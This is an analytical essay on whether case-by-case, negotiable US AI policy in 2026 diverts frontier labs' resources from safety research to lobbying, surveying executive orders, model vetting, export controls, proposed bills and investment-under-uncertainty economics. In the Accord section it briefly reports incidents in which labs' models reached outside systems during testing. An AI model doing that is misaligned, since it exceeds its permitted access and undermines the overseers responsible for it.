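# Does unpredictable AI regulation crowd out labs' spending on safety research?

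## The claim and the steps it depends on

Frontier developers, or labs, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can do tasks from writing software to answering scientific questions. In the United States the term usually means OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) also lists Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft among the American developers, and DeepSeek and Moonshot AI among the Chinese ones. The group changes over time because a frontier model is one that matches or exceeds the best models of its day.

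Safety spending is the money, staff, computing power and management time that labs devote to keeping their models from causing harm. It covers alignment research (getting models to pursue the goals their developers intend), model evaluation (testing what a model can do and how it behaves), safeguards that block dangerous uses, and security against theft and intrusion.

Political spending is the money and time a lab uses to influence government. Lobbying is the most visible part, since American lobbying firms must register each client separately, as Fierce Government Relations did for Anthropic. Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both reached new highs in federal lobbying in early 2026. Political spending also includes gifts to campaign groups. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit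 that campaigns for AI safety and stronger oversight, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). The time a chief executive spends meeting a cabinet secretary counts too.

The claim is that labs put fewer resources into safety research when officials decide case by case how to treat each lab and the lab can bargain over the result. The chance to bargain gives the lab a reason to invest in political influence, and the resources for that come out of safety research. Economists call this displacement crowding out.

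The background to the claim is American AI policy in 2026. A chronology from the Hoover Institution lists the changes: a 2023 order on AI standards under President Biden, its repeal in January 2025, a December 2025 order that sought to override state AI laws, and a June 2026 order that created a voluntary process for labs to share models with federal evaluators. The June order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Fable and Mythos, and Anthropic had to withdraw them. Two weeks after that, OpenAI restricted the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. In August, Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that only a select group of companies would see the government's criteria for vetting models.

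### Unpredictable, discretionary, negotiable

Critics call such decisions "ad hoc" or "arbitrary", which conflates three properties. A decision is unpredictable if firms cannot foresee it. It is discretionary if an official is free to choose the outcome. It is negotiable if firms can change the outcome through offers, arguments or threats.

Unpredictability, discretion and negotiability can each occur without the others. Suppose a law requires an agency to inspect one lab a month, chosen by lottery, using a published checklist. Labs cannot predict when they will be inspected, but officials have no discretion and lobbyists cannot influence the draw. Now suppose a minister may waive a licence fee for any applicant but has refused every request for twenty years. The minister has complete discretion, but everyone knows what the answer will be and asking achieves nothing. Negotiability is harder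 to find on its own, because bargaining usually requires someone who is free to agree. A published settlement scheme comes close if the law requires an agency to halve the fine of any firm that offers to pay for a stated remedy. The firm can lower its fine by making the offer, but the agency cannot refuse and both know the result beforehand.

A firm can benefit from political influence only when regulation is negotiable. A lab facing the inspection lottery would gain nothing from hiring a lobbyist this month, though it might still lobby to change the law. Unpredictability may well also affect safety spending by making a firm more cautious or leading it to put off investment, but those effects do not involve politics.

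Discretion matters because it lets officials single out one company. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for building controls into AI chips, makes this point in passing. Its ruleset would generally be the same for everyone, which makes it hard for whoever sets the rules to exert arbitrary power over a particular actor. Discretionary enforcement, by contrast, can target one developer for its conduct, which the proposal treats as sometimes desirable.

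A decision in May 2026 had all three properties. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, recount how the White House invited lab leaders to watch President Trump sign an earlier version of the June order, then cancelled about three hours before the ceremony. David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, had called that morning with objections that some in the industry shared. The guests did not foresee the decision, one man was free to make it, and by one official's account the call had "derailed" the order. The order would have covered the whole industry, so general rules can also be negotiable while officials are still drafting them.

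### A chain of four steps

Stated in full, the claim has four parts:

1. Government decisions about labs are unpredictable and negotiable.
2. This raises the return on influence, so that an extra dollar or hour spent on officials gains a lab more than it would under fixed rules.
3. Labs therefore spend more on influence.
4. The extra resources come from safety work, and not from profit, cash reserves, products or research into more capable models.

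The chain holds only if all four steps are true, so it can be unlikely even when each step is likely. A reader who gives each step a 70 percent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, should give the whole chain about 24 percent (0.7⁴).

Every step is open to doubt, and even the existence of a decision to negotiate over is disputed. The White House said in July that it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026), and the administration describes its process as voluntary. But the same article reports export control threats and negotiations with several agencies that were sometimes at odds, which are hard to reconcile with a voluntary process.

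When rules are negotiable, labs might benefit from safety work as well as from influence. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restored limited access to Mythos after writing that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress". Fable came back with new guardrails. If officials want better safeguards in exchange, a lab can bargain by doing safety work. The crowding-out claim holds only if access to officials and their goodwill matter more than safeguards in these negotiations.

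Companies also may not spend much on influence even when its return is high, because a phone call costs almost nothing. Fear can keep them quiet too. PYMNTS, citing Politico, reported that industry representatives were wary of pressing the White House for clearer answers in case they provoked export controls or some other blunt response. An adviser to the labs described them as "walking on eggshells". That sort of unpredictability could suppress lobbying, at least open lobbying.

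The labs are rich. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's share-offering documents, puts the money Anthropic has raised at $141 billion and its cash on hand at $131 billion. Its gift to Public First Action comes to about 0.015 percent of that cash. Anthropic could therefore pay for politics without cutting a safety team's budget, but these figures don't show whether it does, and a lab can also run short of resources other than money.

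### What counts as crowding out

Let S₁ be a lab's actual safety spending over a period in which its political spending rose. Let S₀ be what it would have spent on safety over that period if its political spending had stayed the same. Crowding out is the difference, S₀ − S₁, but only S₁ can be observed.

Crowding out depends on what a lab would otherwise have spent on safety. Suppose a lab's safety budget grows from $100 million to $150 million in a year, while its political spending grows from $5 million to $15 million. If safety spending would have reached $150 million anyway, there was no crowding out. If it would have reached $158 million, $8 million of the extra $10 million for politics came out of safety. If it would have reached only $140 million, but the lab promised officials additional tests while lobbying, the political effort raised safety spending by $10 million. The accounts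 look identical in all three cases, so if lobbying and safety budgets rise together, that neither proves nor refutes the claim. A falling safety budget would not settle the question either, since a price war or a rival's new model could cause the fall. Telling these cases apart requires a comparison, such as one between a lab that suddenly faced negotiable decisions and a similar lab that did not.

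The displacement could occur in any of four resources, and they behave differently.

Money is the easiest resource to replace, because a lab can raise more. Skilled people are scarcer. In June 2026, Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington over a weekend to argue against the export controls (Fortune, 2026). The trip took time away from safety research only if the staff would otherwise have spent that time on it, and they might just as easily have been improving a product.

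Executives' attention is even scarcer, because a company has only one chief executive to send to meetings. When the White House cancelled the May ceremony, some of the invited executives were already flying there. A lost day costs little in dollars, but it may delay a safety decision that only those executives can make.

Computing power is the resource least likely to be diverted from safety research. Lobbying uses almost none, so any crowding out would have to be indirect, for instance if a lab ran tests chosen to satisfy officials instead of tests its own researchers thought more informative.

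That last possibility shows a problem with the definitions, because an evaluation that a lab runs to reassure a government is both safety work and political work. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on CNBC after the GPT-5.6 negotiations that "you really want to be confident in your safety claims", because otherwise the world would quickly become uncomfortable. Counting all such evaluations as political work would show crowding out where a lab has only tested its model for a demanding audience, while counting them all as safety work would include tests that exist mainly for show.

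### Who makes the claim and who disputes it

People across the political spectrum have argued for the early steps in the chain. In a July 2026 commentary, the libertarian Cato Institute argued that the industry had no clear public standard for a safe model, that Anthropic needed private talks to get the export controls lifted, and that such unchecked power invites "subjective cronyism". The Center for American Progress, on the left, warned that a president could hold back one company's model while clearing a competitor's. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, wrote in *What Should Be Done* (2026) that nobody, including the administration, knew what a lab had to do to get a model approved. Ball disclosed that he was about to join OpenAI. The Washington Examiner's *The White House gave Big Tech an AI cheat sheet* argues that the White House favours large companies over smaller ones, which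 do not learn the criteria.

Others put more of the blame on companies. A writer for Mises Wire argues that Anthropic, by presenting AI as dangerous and itself as uniquely responsible, invited the government to intervene in the market in its favour. The writer concedes that the administration has targeted Anthropic more than any other lab, which would suggest the strategy has worked poorly. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* offers a precedent from broadcasting, where licences gave their holders economic power, which they turned into political power for their own benefit.

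These arguments support the idea that discretion encourages influence-seeking, but they do not extend to safety budgets. Cato's commentary does not mention those budgets, and Ball's safety concern is that restricted releases slow labs' learning, because labs learn to improve safeguards from large-scale use. Crowding out is more an inference from such criticisms than a position any of these critics has defended.

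The main rival explanation is competition. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reports industry critics' view that the rewards for speed will always outweigh those for caution, with more than $7 trillion going into AI over five years by Goldman Sachs' estimate. If they are right, labs would put speed ahead of safety even if they did no lobbying. Altman's remarks suggest that official pressure can instead increase safety work, though he was a chief executive who had just won a wide release and had every reason to call the negotiations "a very productive process". Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports that Anthropic warned investors its safety stance could itself attract "disproportionate regulatory action". Such a penalty would discourage safety work directly, rather than by competing with it for money.

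Some writers would accept the shift of resources and deny that it is a loss. The post *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)* urges people who fund and do safety research to spend more on lobbying and policy, using research money if necessary ("p(doom)" is the probability of an AI catastrophe). Anthropic's gift to a group that campaigns for stronger oversight fits that reasoning. *Radical Optionality* defends flexible powers for a different reason. It argues that governments cannot yet know which AI risks to regulate, so they should build institutions that can respond to a wide range of scenarios.

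No published study appears to test the claim directly on AI labs. The nearest theoretical work treats regulation as a given. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), a regulator announces minimum safety levels, one company builds a general model, and specialist companies then adapt it. Because the minimums are fixed in advance, the companies have nothing to lobby for. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) also studies fixed minimums, and finds that the more a model's provider invests in safety, the less the firms building on that model invest themselves. This displacement is between companies and does not involve political spending. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) instead examines influence on regulation, through the public comments that bring evidence to regulators. A direct test would have to track one lab's political and safety spending through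 a change in how far it could bargain with the government.

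## Which government decisions about AI labs are negotiable

The United States has no federal statute setting out what a frontier developer must do before releasing a model there. As of the end of 2026, the federal government instead uses executive orders, a voluntary agreement with six companies, export controls and direct requests. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) called the result a "shadow AI policy", in which officials intervene company by company and publish few standards. Some states have their own laws, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

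The table sorts these instruments by the features that affect bargaining. A lab has the most reason to seek officials' favor when one person decides, the criteria are secret or absent, notice is short, and the lab cannot appeal in court.

| Instrument | Who decides | Criteria | Notice | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Six companies and a federal task force, by agreement | Four general kinds of safety control | Four weeks for the first deadlines | None, but nothing is binding |
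| Vetting of models before release | Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) | Classified | Up to 30 days of government access before the first outside release | No enforceable rights |
| Export controls on AI models | Commerce Secretary | None published | Little or none | In practice, talks with officials |
| Export licences for chips | Commerce Department, with other agencies | Partly public, case by case | Varies; sometimes a letter to one firm | Inside the department; courts play little part |
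| December 2025 order against state AI laws | Attorney General picks the cases, judges decide them | Whether the state law is lawful | Court timetables | Higher courts |
| State AI laws | Legislatures, then state enforcers | In the statute | Dates in the statute | Courts |

### The Accord on Super Intelligence

An executive order of 29 September 2026 told agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence" in official communications but did not change the legal definition of AI (Wiley, 2026, *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*).

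On the same day, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the Accord, a two-page document that Trump published on his social media platform. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how well it follows its developers' intentions, during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking into systems.
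2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

The clause about hacking was a response to recent incidents, disclosed by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, in which their models reached outside systems during testing.

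The Accord creates no regulatory requirement. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves. The Accord says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, and the companies agreed to meet regularly to write standards.

Five days later Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It would consult AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and critical infrastructure operators, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted that Trump did not say what powers it would have. Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the task force adopted a charter in mid-October.

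The Accord itself had no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that officials and company leaders agreed on at a meeting on 3 December. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the whole agreement as "nonbinding".

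The Accord complicates the crowding-out claim because companies and officials negotiated a list of safety work. Auditors' fees and a monitoring team's salaries are safety spending, so the time executives gave to politics may have raised safety budgets in this case.

How much the Accord adds depends on what each lab would have done anyway. A lab that already has people monitoring its models could meet the first deadline by changing those people's titles. The January standards are internal, so each company can write standards it already meets. The Accord probably adds most at the company with the weakest controls in September.

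It also gives labs little to lobby for directly, because a company that misses a deadline incurs no penalty. Two smaller incentives remain. Congress might one day copy the standards that the companies write together, which gives each lab a reason to help write them. The officials involved also belong to an administration that decides other matters, and a lab's reputation for cooperation could influence those decisions.

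### Vetting models before release

The June 2026 order, Executive Order 14409, set up the government's process for examining AI models before release (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). Officials first build a classified set of tests of how well models can carry out or assist cyberattacks. The director of the NSA, the government's electronic intelligence agency, then consults colleagues and sets the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".

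Developers can ask the government whether a model they are still building qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", the first outside organisations to use it. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The order rules out mandatory licensing. It also creates no right enforceable in court, so a lab that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model cannot appeal under the order.

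In a client alert, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026), the law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the order defines neither "covered frontier model" nor "trusted partners", and that the government may never disclose the threshold. The firm therefore suggests that companies building models with advanced cyber abilities consider approaching federal agencies directly. Law firms earn fees from such contacts, but the advice follows from the order's text, since a lab can learn the threshold only by asking. The state laws instead use a published threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, so a lab can work out for itself whether it meets it.

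If the NSA ran the same tests on every model and applied one fixed threshold, labs could not foresee the result, but lobbying would not change it. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, supports this part of the order, arguing that any workable mandatory system would need to be built on a government benchmark that can detect a dangerous level of ability.

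But nobody outside the process can check whether officials apply the threshold that way. The White House finished the framework by its August deadline but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). It was still unpublished in October. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed among the unknowns which models the framework covers and whether participating labs may still share models with foreign governments.

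The select group of companies shown the framework mostly excludes developers of open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). In September, 28 organisations, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen, asked Trump to publish the framework. Their *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, accepted that some parts might need to stay confidential but warned that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could entrench them. A small lab that hasn't seen the framework would gain a good deal from one well-placed contact in Washington.

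Companies also helped shape the rules. The order directs officials to design the framework "with AI developers". The lobbying firm BGR reports in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that the government's preview window shrank from 90 days in the earlier draft to 30 in the order Trump signed. Sean Cooksey, a BGR director and former counsel to Vice President Vance, called this a "minor win" for the industry and for David Sacks. The rest of the draft hardly changed. BGR has an interest in showing that lobbying works, but the change in the window is a matter of record, and it cut the time a lab might have to wait by two thirds.

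### When a voluntary process is hard to refuse

Whether labs can really stay out of the vetting process is disputed. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have made vetting mandatory without invoking an existing statute or getting a new one from Congress, and that courts would quickly stop any attempt to do so. If that is right, a lab can refuse, and officials have less to bargain with than critics fear.

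The events of the summer suggest the opposite. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's AI testing centre examine early versions of their models, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. Meta had not joined, and in late June the White House publicly urged it to, according to Hale (2026), in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*. By then the Commerce Department had imposed its export controls on Anthropic. Two weeks after those controls, OpenAI complied and limited the release of GPT-5.6, but said that such a process should not become "the long-term default", as RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports. The Center for American Progress reads the treatment of Anthropic as an implicit threat to every later model.

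Courts can strike down a licensing scheme only if someone sues, and a lab that agrees to a government request has nothing to sue over. For a company with a finished model, a lawsuit could delay release longer than the restriction itself would. Officials therefore have power over release dates even without legal authority to set them.

The two best-known decisions also came before the framework existed. OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 on 26 June and got approval for a wide launch on 8 July, more than three weeks before officials finished the framework, so neither the framework's published criteria nor its secret ones settled the matter. Decisions since August may follow the classified threshold more closely, but outsiders cannot know.

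It was unclear that June which official a lab should persuade. Axios reported that a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, led to the withdrawal of Anthropic's models. Yet Amazon had taken its concerns about those models to Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, who has no direct role in testing AI. Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, disagreed over who should lead. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had helped reopen the government's contacts with Anthropic. Axios concluded that companies could be "navigating personalities and broader politics as much as policy". A lab may therefore need to build relationships with four offices instead of one, which raises the cost of influence as well as the return.

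The concessions officials ask for also matter. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that pre-release vetting lets an administration extract concessions because the government can hold up a lab's revenue. It says these concessions might serve the public at first but fears they could later restrict speech. A lab that makes a concession unrelated to safety bears the burden of both the negotiation and the concession itself.

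### State laws and chip exports

The December 2025 executive order against state AI laws creates a different kind of uncertainty. It gave the Attorney General 30 days to set up a task force solely to challenge state laws that conflict with federal policy, according to *Trump Signs Executive Order Targeting State AI Laws* (National Law Review, 2025). The target is any state AI law that the government considers "unconstitutional, preempted [overridden by federal law], or otherwise unlawful" (quoted in Edwards, *Executive Order Seeks to Challenge Restrictive State AI Laws*, 2026). The order also makes some federal funding depend on states not having "onerous" laws, as *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (McDermott) explains.

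This makes the future of state rules hard for a lab to predict. Latham & Watkins expected several of the order's measures to face legal obstacles and thought its impact unclear. A lab can try to influence which laws the task force challenges, since the word "onerous" leaves officials room to choose, or lobby for an administration friendly to its view of state regulation. But it cannot bargain with the judge once a case is in court, where the outcome depends on legal argument. The order therefore fits "unpredictable" much better than "negotiable" in the claim's first step.

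Chip export licences come closest to being negotiated for a price. A company needs a licence from the Commerce Department to sell advanced AI chips to China. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that this requirement now covered the H20, a chip designed to stay within earlier limits, and Nvidia warned investors of charges of up to $5.5 billion. In July, days after its chief executive Jensen Huang met Trump, Nvidia announced that officials had assured it of licences. In August Trump confirmed that Nvidia and its rival AMD would give the government 15 percent of their revenue from these sales.

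That December, in the same week as the order on state laws, the administration decided to let Nvidia export the more powerful H200 chip to China. Trump set the government's share at 25 percent this time. Under a January 2026 rule, the Commerce Department reviews such exports case by case instead of presuming it will refuse them. The rule also sets conditions, including independent testing of the chips in the United States. These conditions make the process more predictable than a presidential announcement, though officials still judge each application.

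A company refused an export licence has few ways to challenge the decision. It can appeal within the Commerce Department, but the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main statute on such exports, exempts these decisions from the law companies ordinarily use to challenge federal agencies in court. Officials can also speed up licensing for companies they favour. Axios reports that firms selected for a federal programme to promote AI exports get faster licence reviews and priority access to government credit.

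Nvidia's experience is strong evidence that a company can pay for a better outcome in parts of American AI policy. It is weaker evidence about safety research, because Nvidia makes most of its money from chips and the frontier developers are mostly its customers. The developers have an interest in the licences, which affect how much computing power their Chinese competitors can buy, but they don't apply for them. The claim fits labs more directly when the Commerce Department applies export controls to their own models, as it did to Anthropic's.

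### What Congress might put in its place

Three proposals in Congress would replace some of this with statute, but none had become law by early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), a comparison in the newsletter Transformer, reports that all three would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. By contrast, the White House's legislative framework would override state AI laws and create no new regulator, according to a machine-generated summary in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents (*White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*).

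Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, in its revised form, sets no binding federal safety standards. It is probably the lightest of the three for a lab's daily work. But without binding standards, a regulator with the power to block dangerous models has to decide what "dangerous" means each time, which would give a lab a strong reason to argue its case in person.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. It would create the most frequent occasions for bargaining, because the government would have to decide on every major release. Labs' ability to bargain would depend on the criteria for approval, since an agency that must approve any model that passes a published test has little to negotiate.

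The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, combines rules with wide discretion. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Because there is no agreed unit for capability growth, much about those limits would be open to argument. The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. Judges and juries would settle those claims, so a lab could reduce its exposure by making its models safer but not by appealing to the White House. Most of the measures would start only after 18 months, which gives companies time to prepare and to lobby.

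A power to block models need not be open to private bargaining. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let presidents temporarily restrict a model, provided they disclose the decision and courts can review it, and perhaps Congress can overturn it. It sees the FRONTIER Act as an early attempt at such a system. Then a rival company or a reporter could see what an official had granted, and a lab with a bad relationship with the president could turn to the courts, and perhaps to Congress.

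*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs and a government power to block risky training. Amodei would also have labs wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. The waiting period is almost a pure rule, because once a statute fixes the number of days, labs can argue only over whether a new model is "much stronger" than the last. The power to block training is discretionary, and Amodei's support for it shows that a lab's leader can think some discretion is worth its risks. Axios reported that Sacks dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain.

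### Measuring predictability

So far the evidence that policy is unpredictable consists of individual episodes. Baker, Bloom and Davis (2016), *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty*, introduced the standard way economists measure policy uncertainty over time. They searched ten large American newspapers for articles containing a word from each of three groups: "economy" or "economic"; "uncertain" or "uncertainty"; and a policy term such as "Congress", "legislation", "regulation" or "White House".

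For each newspaper and month, they divided the number of such articles by the total number the paper printed, so that papers with more articles would not score higher just because of their size. They then divided each paper's series by its own standard deviation, so that one volatile paper would not dominate, and averaged the ten results. If *z* is that average for a month and *M* is its mean from 1985 to 2009, the index is 100 × *z* / *M*. A reading of 200 means that such articles were twice as common as in the base period, after these adjustments.

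Counting words is a crude way to measure uncertainty about economic policy, so students checked the method by reading some 12,000 articles and judging whether each really discussed it. An index based on their judgments had a correlation of 0.86 with the one based on word counts, using quarterly data. Left-leaning and right-leaning newspapers also gave similar results, which makes it less likely that the index merely tracks how much editors dislike a president.

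The index has several limits when applied to AI labs. It measures newspaper coverage, and an executive may know far more or far less than reporters do. It covers the whole economy, while the events of June 2026 affected one company first. Most importantly, it cannot distinguish unpredictable decisions from negotiable ones. A surprise court ruling and a surprise presidential deal could raise it equally, although lobbying would help only with the deal.

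No equivalent index for AI policy seems to have come into general use. The search terms look easy to adapt, by adding a fourth group of words for AI and extending the policy terms to include "export controls" and "executive order". Choosing a base period is harder, because newspapers wrote little about AI regulation before 2023, so almost any recent month would look extreme. An index drawn from government documents would have a further problem, because agencies began to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in September.

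For this claim, a record of individual decisions would be more useful than a count of articles. It would show whether the criteria for each decision were public beforehand, how many days' notice the company had, and whether the outcome changed after the company met officials. The decision on GPT-5.6 would count as negotiable on the last item because a wide launch followed OpenAI's talks with the government, although officials might have approved it on the same day without them. The record would also have to include releases that passed without incident, which rarely make the news, because a list of disputes alone would make the system look more arbitrary than it is.

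### Where the first step holds

The claim's first step is that government decisions about labs are unpredictable and negotiable. This is true of a small but valuable set of decisions: when a lab may release its most capable models, to whom, and whether it may offer them abroad. In June 2026 officials made such decisions without published criteria, then relaxed them after talks with the companies. The Pentagon's separate decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk belongs in the same group. Chip licences are at least as negotiable, but Nvidia does most of the negotiating.

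Other decisions fit the claim less well. Companies negotiated the Accord, but it has no penalties and consists of safety work. The order against state laws adds uncertainty that courts will mostly resolve. The vetting framework's secret threshold would leave little to bargain over if officials applied it consistently, but it would be the strongest support for the claim if they bent it for favoured companies. A reader who gave the first step a 70 percent chance for AI policy as a whole could reasonably give it a higher chance for the release of a frontier model and a lower one for almost everything else.

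## How uncertainty about future rules delays investment

A lab planning its safety work in late 2026 cannot know which rules that work will have to satisfy. It may put off a safety project until the rules are clear, and it then spends less on safety in the meantime, even if it never talks to an official.

Safety spending that is delayed by uncertainty would look the same in a lab's accounts as spending that is crowded out. Anyone testing the crowding-out claim therefore needs to know how much delay to expect from uncertainty alone.

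### Why a profitable project can be worth postponing

The basic argument for waiting comes from Bernanke (1980), *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*. It assumes that a firm cannot undo the investment and will learn more about the returns if it waits. The published version, Bernanke (1983), describes a trade-off between the extra returns from committing early and the value of better information. A later survey by Robert Pindyck, *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, observes that firms cannot undo most investments but can delay them, and his 1994 textbook with Avinash Dixit made the argument standard. Economists call the firm's right to invest now or later a real option, because it resembles a financial option to buy a share.

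Suppose the government has proposed a testing standard for frontier models and will decide on it in a year. For 100 (say, $100 million), a lab can build a testing facility that meets the standard. The facility will be worth 180 to the lab if the government adopts the standard and 60 if it doesn't, and the lab thinks the odds are even. If the lab builds now, its expected gain is

0.5 × 180 + 0.5 × 60 − 100 = 20.

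If it waits a year, it will build only if the government adopts the standard, for a gain of 80. With a discount rate of 10 percent, that chance is worth

0.5 × 80 / 1.1 ≈ 36.

So the lab should wait, although building now is profitable. Avoiding an even chance of losing 40 is worth about 18 today, while postponing an expected gain of 20 by a year costs about 2. This follows Bernanke's rule that a firm should invest now only if delay would cost more than the probability that news will reveal a mistake, multiplied by the expected size of that mistake. The rule doesn't depend on risk aversion, since the lab in the example cares only about its average gain.

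Now suppose the lab is considering general safety research that also costs 100 but is worth 120 whatever the government decides. Starting now yields a net gain of 20, and starting in a year yields 20 / 1.1, or about 18, in today's terms. The research is worth doing under any decision, so the lab has no reason to wait.

Uncertainty should therefore cause more delay in work designed for one rule than in work that is useful to the lab under any rule. A facility designed around one agency's tests is the first kind, while research into detecting deceptive models is closer to the second. But if a lab would do general research only because it expects a law to require it, the research's value to the lab also depends on the law, and the lab may wait.

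The numbers in the example are invented, so it helps to know how much each would have to change, with the others fixed, for the lab to build immediately.

| Feature of the example | Starting value | The lab builds now if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the government adopts the standard | 50% | above about 85% |
| Facility's value without the standard | 60 | above about 93 |
| Facility's value with the standard | 180 | above 540 |
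| Cost of building after the decision | 100 | above 136 |
| Time until the decision | 1 year | more than about 7 years |

Some testing facilities might pass the second threshold. If most of a facility's cost is chips, the lab could use them to train models or serve customers, so the facility would keep much of its value without the standard. A team of specialists in one agency's reporting rules would keep much less of its value.

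Short deadlines also give labs less reason to wait, because building in a hurry costs more. If labs expect more four-week deadlines like the Accord's, some preparation before a decision makes sense.

The last row implies, oddly, that secret or case-by-case regulation may not delay investment. Bernanke notes that uncertainty has no effect on the timing of investment if it is unlikely to shrink soon. A pending bill gives labs a reason to wait because a vote in Congress would reduce their uncertainty, but a classified framework with no publication date doesn't, unless a lab can learn its contents privately.

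In the example, an official who told the lab today what the government will decide would raise the lab's expected gain from about 36 to 40. The tip is worth little, less than 4, because the lab can get the same information free by waiting. Unpredictability alone is therefore a weak reason to seek contacts in Washington, at least when the decision is a year away and the lab cannot change it.

A lab may also have to choose between designs. Bernanke gives the example of a country that imports energy just after exporters have formed a cartel. Investors can buy machines that use a lot of energy, which are the better investment if the cartel collapses, or efficient machines, which are better if it lasts. Investors may buy neither until the cartel's future is clearer, even though both kinds are certain to earn something and idle money earns nothing. A lab might similarly hesitate between building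 a secure facility for classified government tests and an open one for outside auditors.

### When a rule might not last

Doubts can reduce investment even when no date will settle them. Rodrik (1989), in *Policy Uncertainty and Private Investment in Developing Countries*, a draft of an article published in 1991, considers a reform that makes one activity more profitable but that the government might reverse in any year. An investor has to pay to enter the activity and pay again to leave. If a reversal would drive the investor out, entering is worthwhile only if the extra yearly return is at least

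ρε + π(ε + θ),

where ε is the cost of entry and θ the cost of exit, both as shares of the capital invested, ρ is the investor's discount rate and π is the yearly probability of reversal. The first term spreads the entry cost over time. The second acts like a tax on investment.

Rodrik supposes that entry and exit together cost three quarters of the capital. A 10 percent yearly chance of reversal then has the same effect as a tax of 7.5 percentage points a year, or $7.5 million a year on a $100 million facility. A 20 percent chance doubles that. Even a reform that raises returns by 10 points gives investors less reason to invest than before if it replaces a stable policy with one that has more than a 13.3 percent yearly chance of reversal.

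AI labs have reason to be uncertain about future rules. President Biden's 2023 order on AI standards lasted less than two years, and the Accord is not binding. A lab that built an expensive auditing system around either one would have to plan for policy to change again.

Fabrizio (2013), in *The Effect of Regulatory Uncertainty on Investment*, tested whether a state's past policy reversals discourage investment. Many American states require electricity suppliers to get a minimum share of their power from renewable sources. Some of these states had earlier passed and then repealed laws restructuring their electricity industries. Fabrizio treated a repeal as a sign that a state's rules might not last, and found that firms invested less in response to the renewable requirements in those states than in others.

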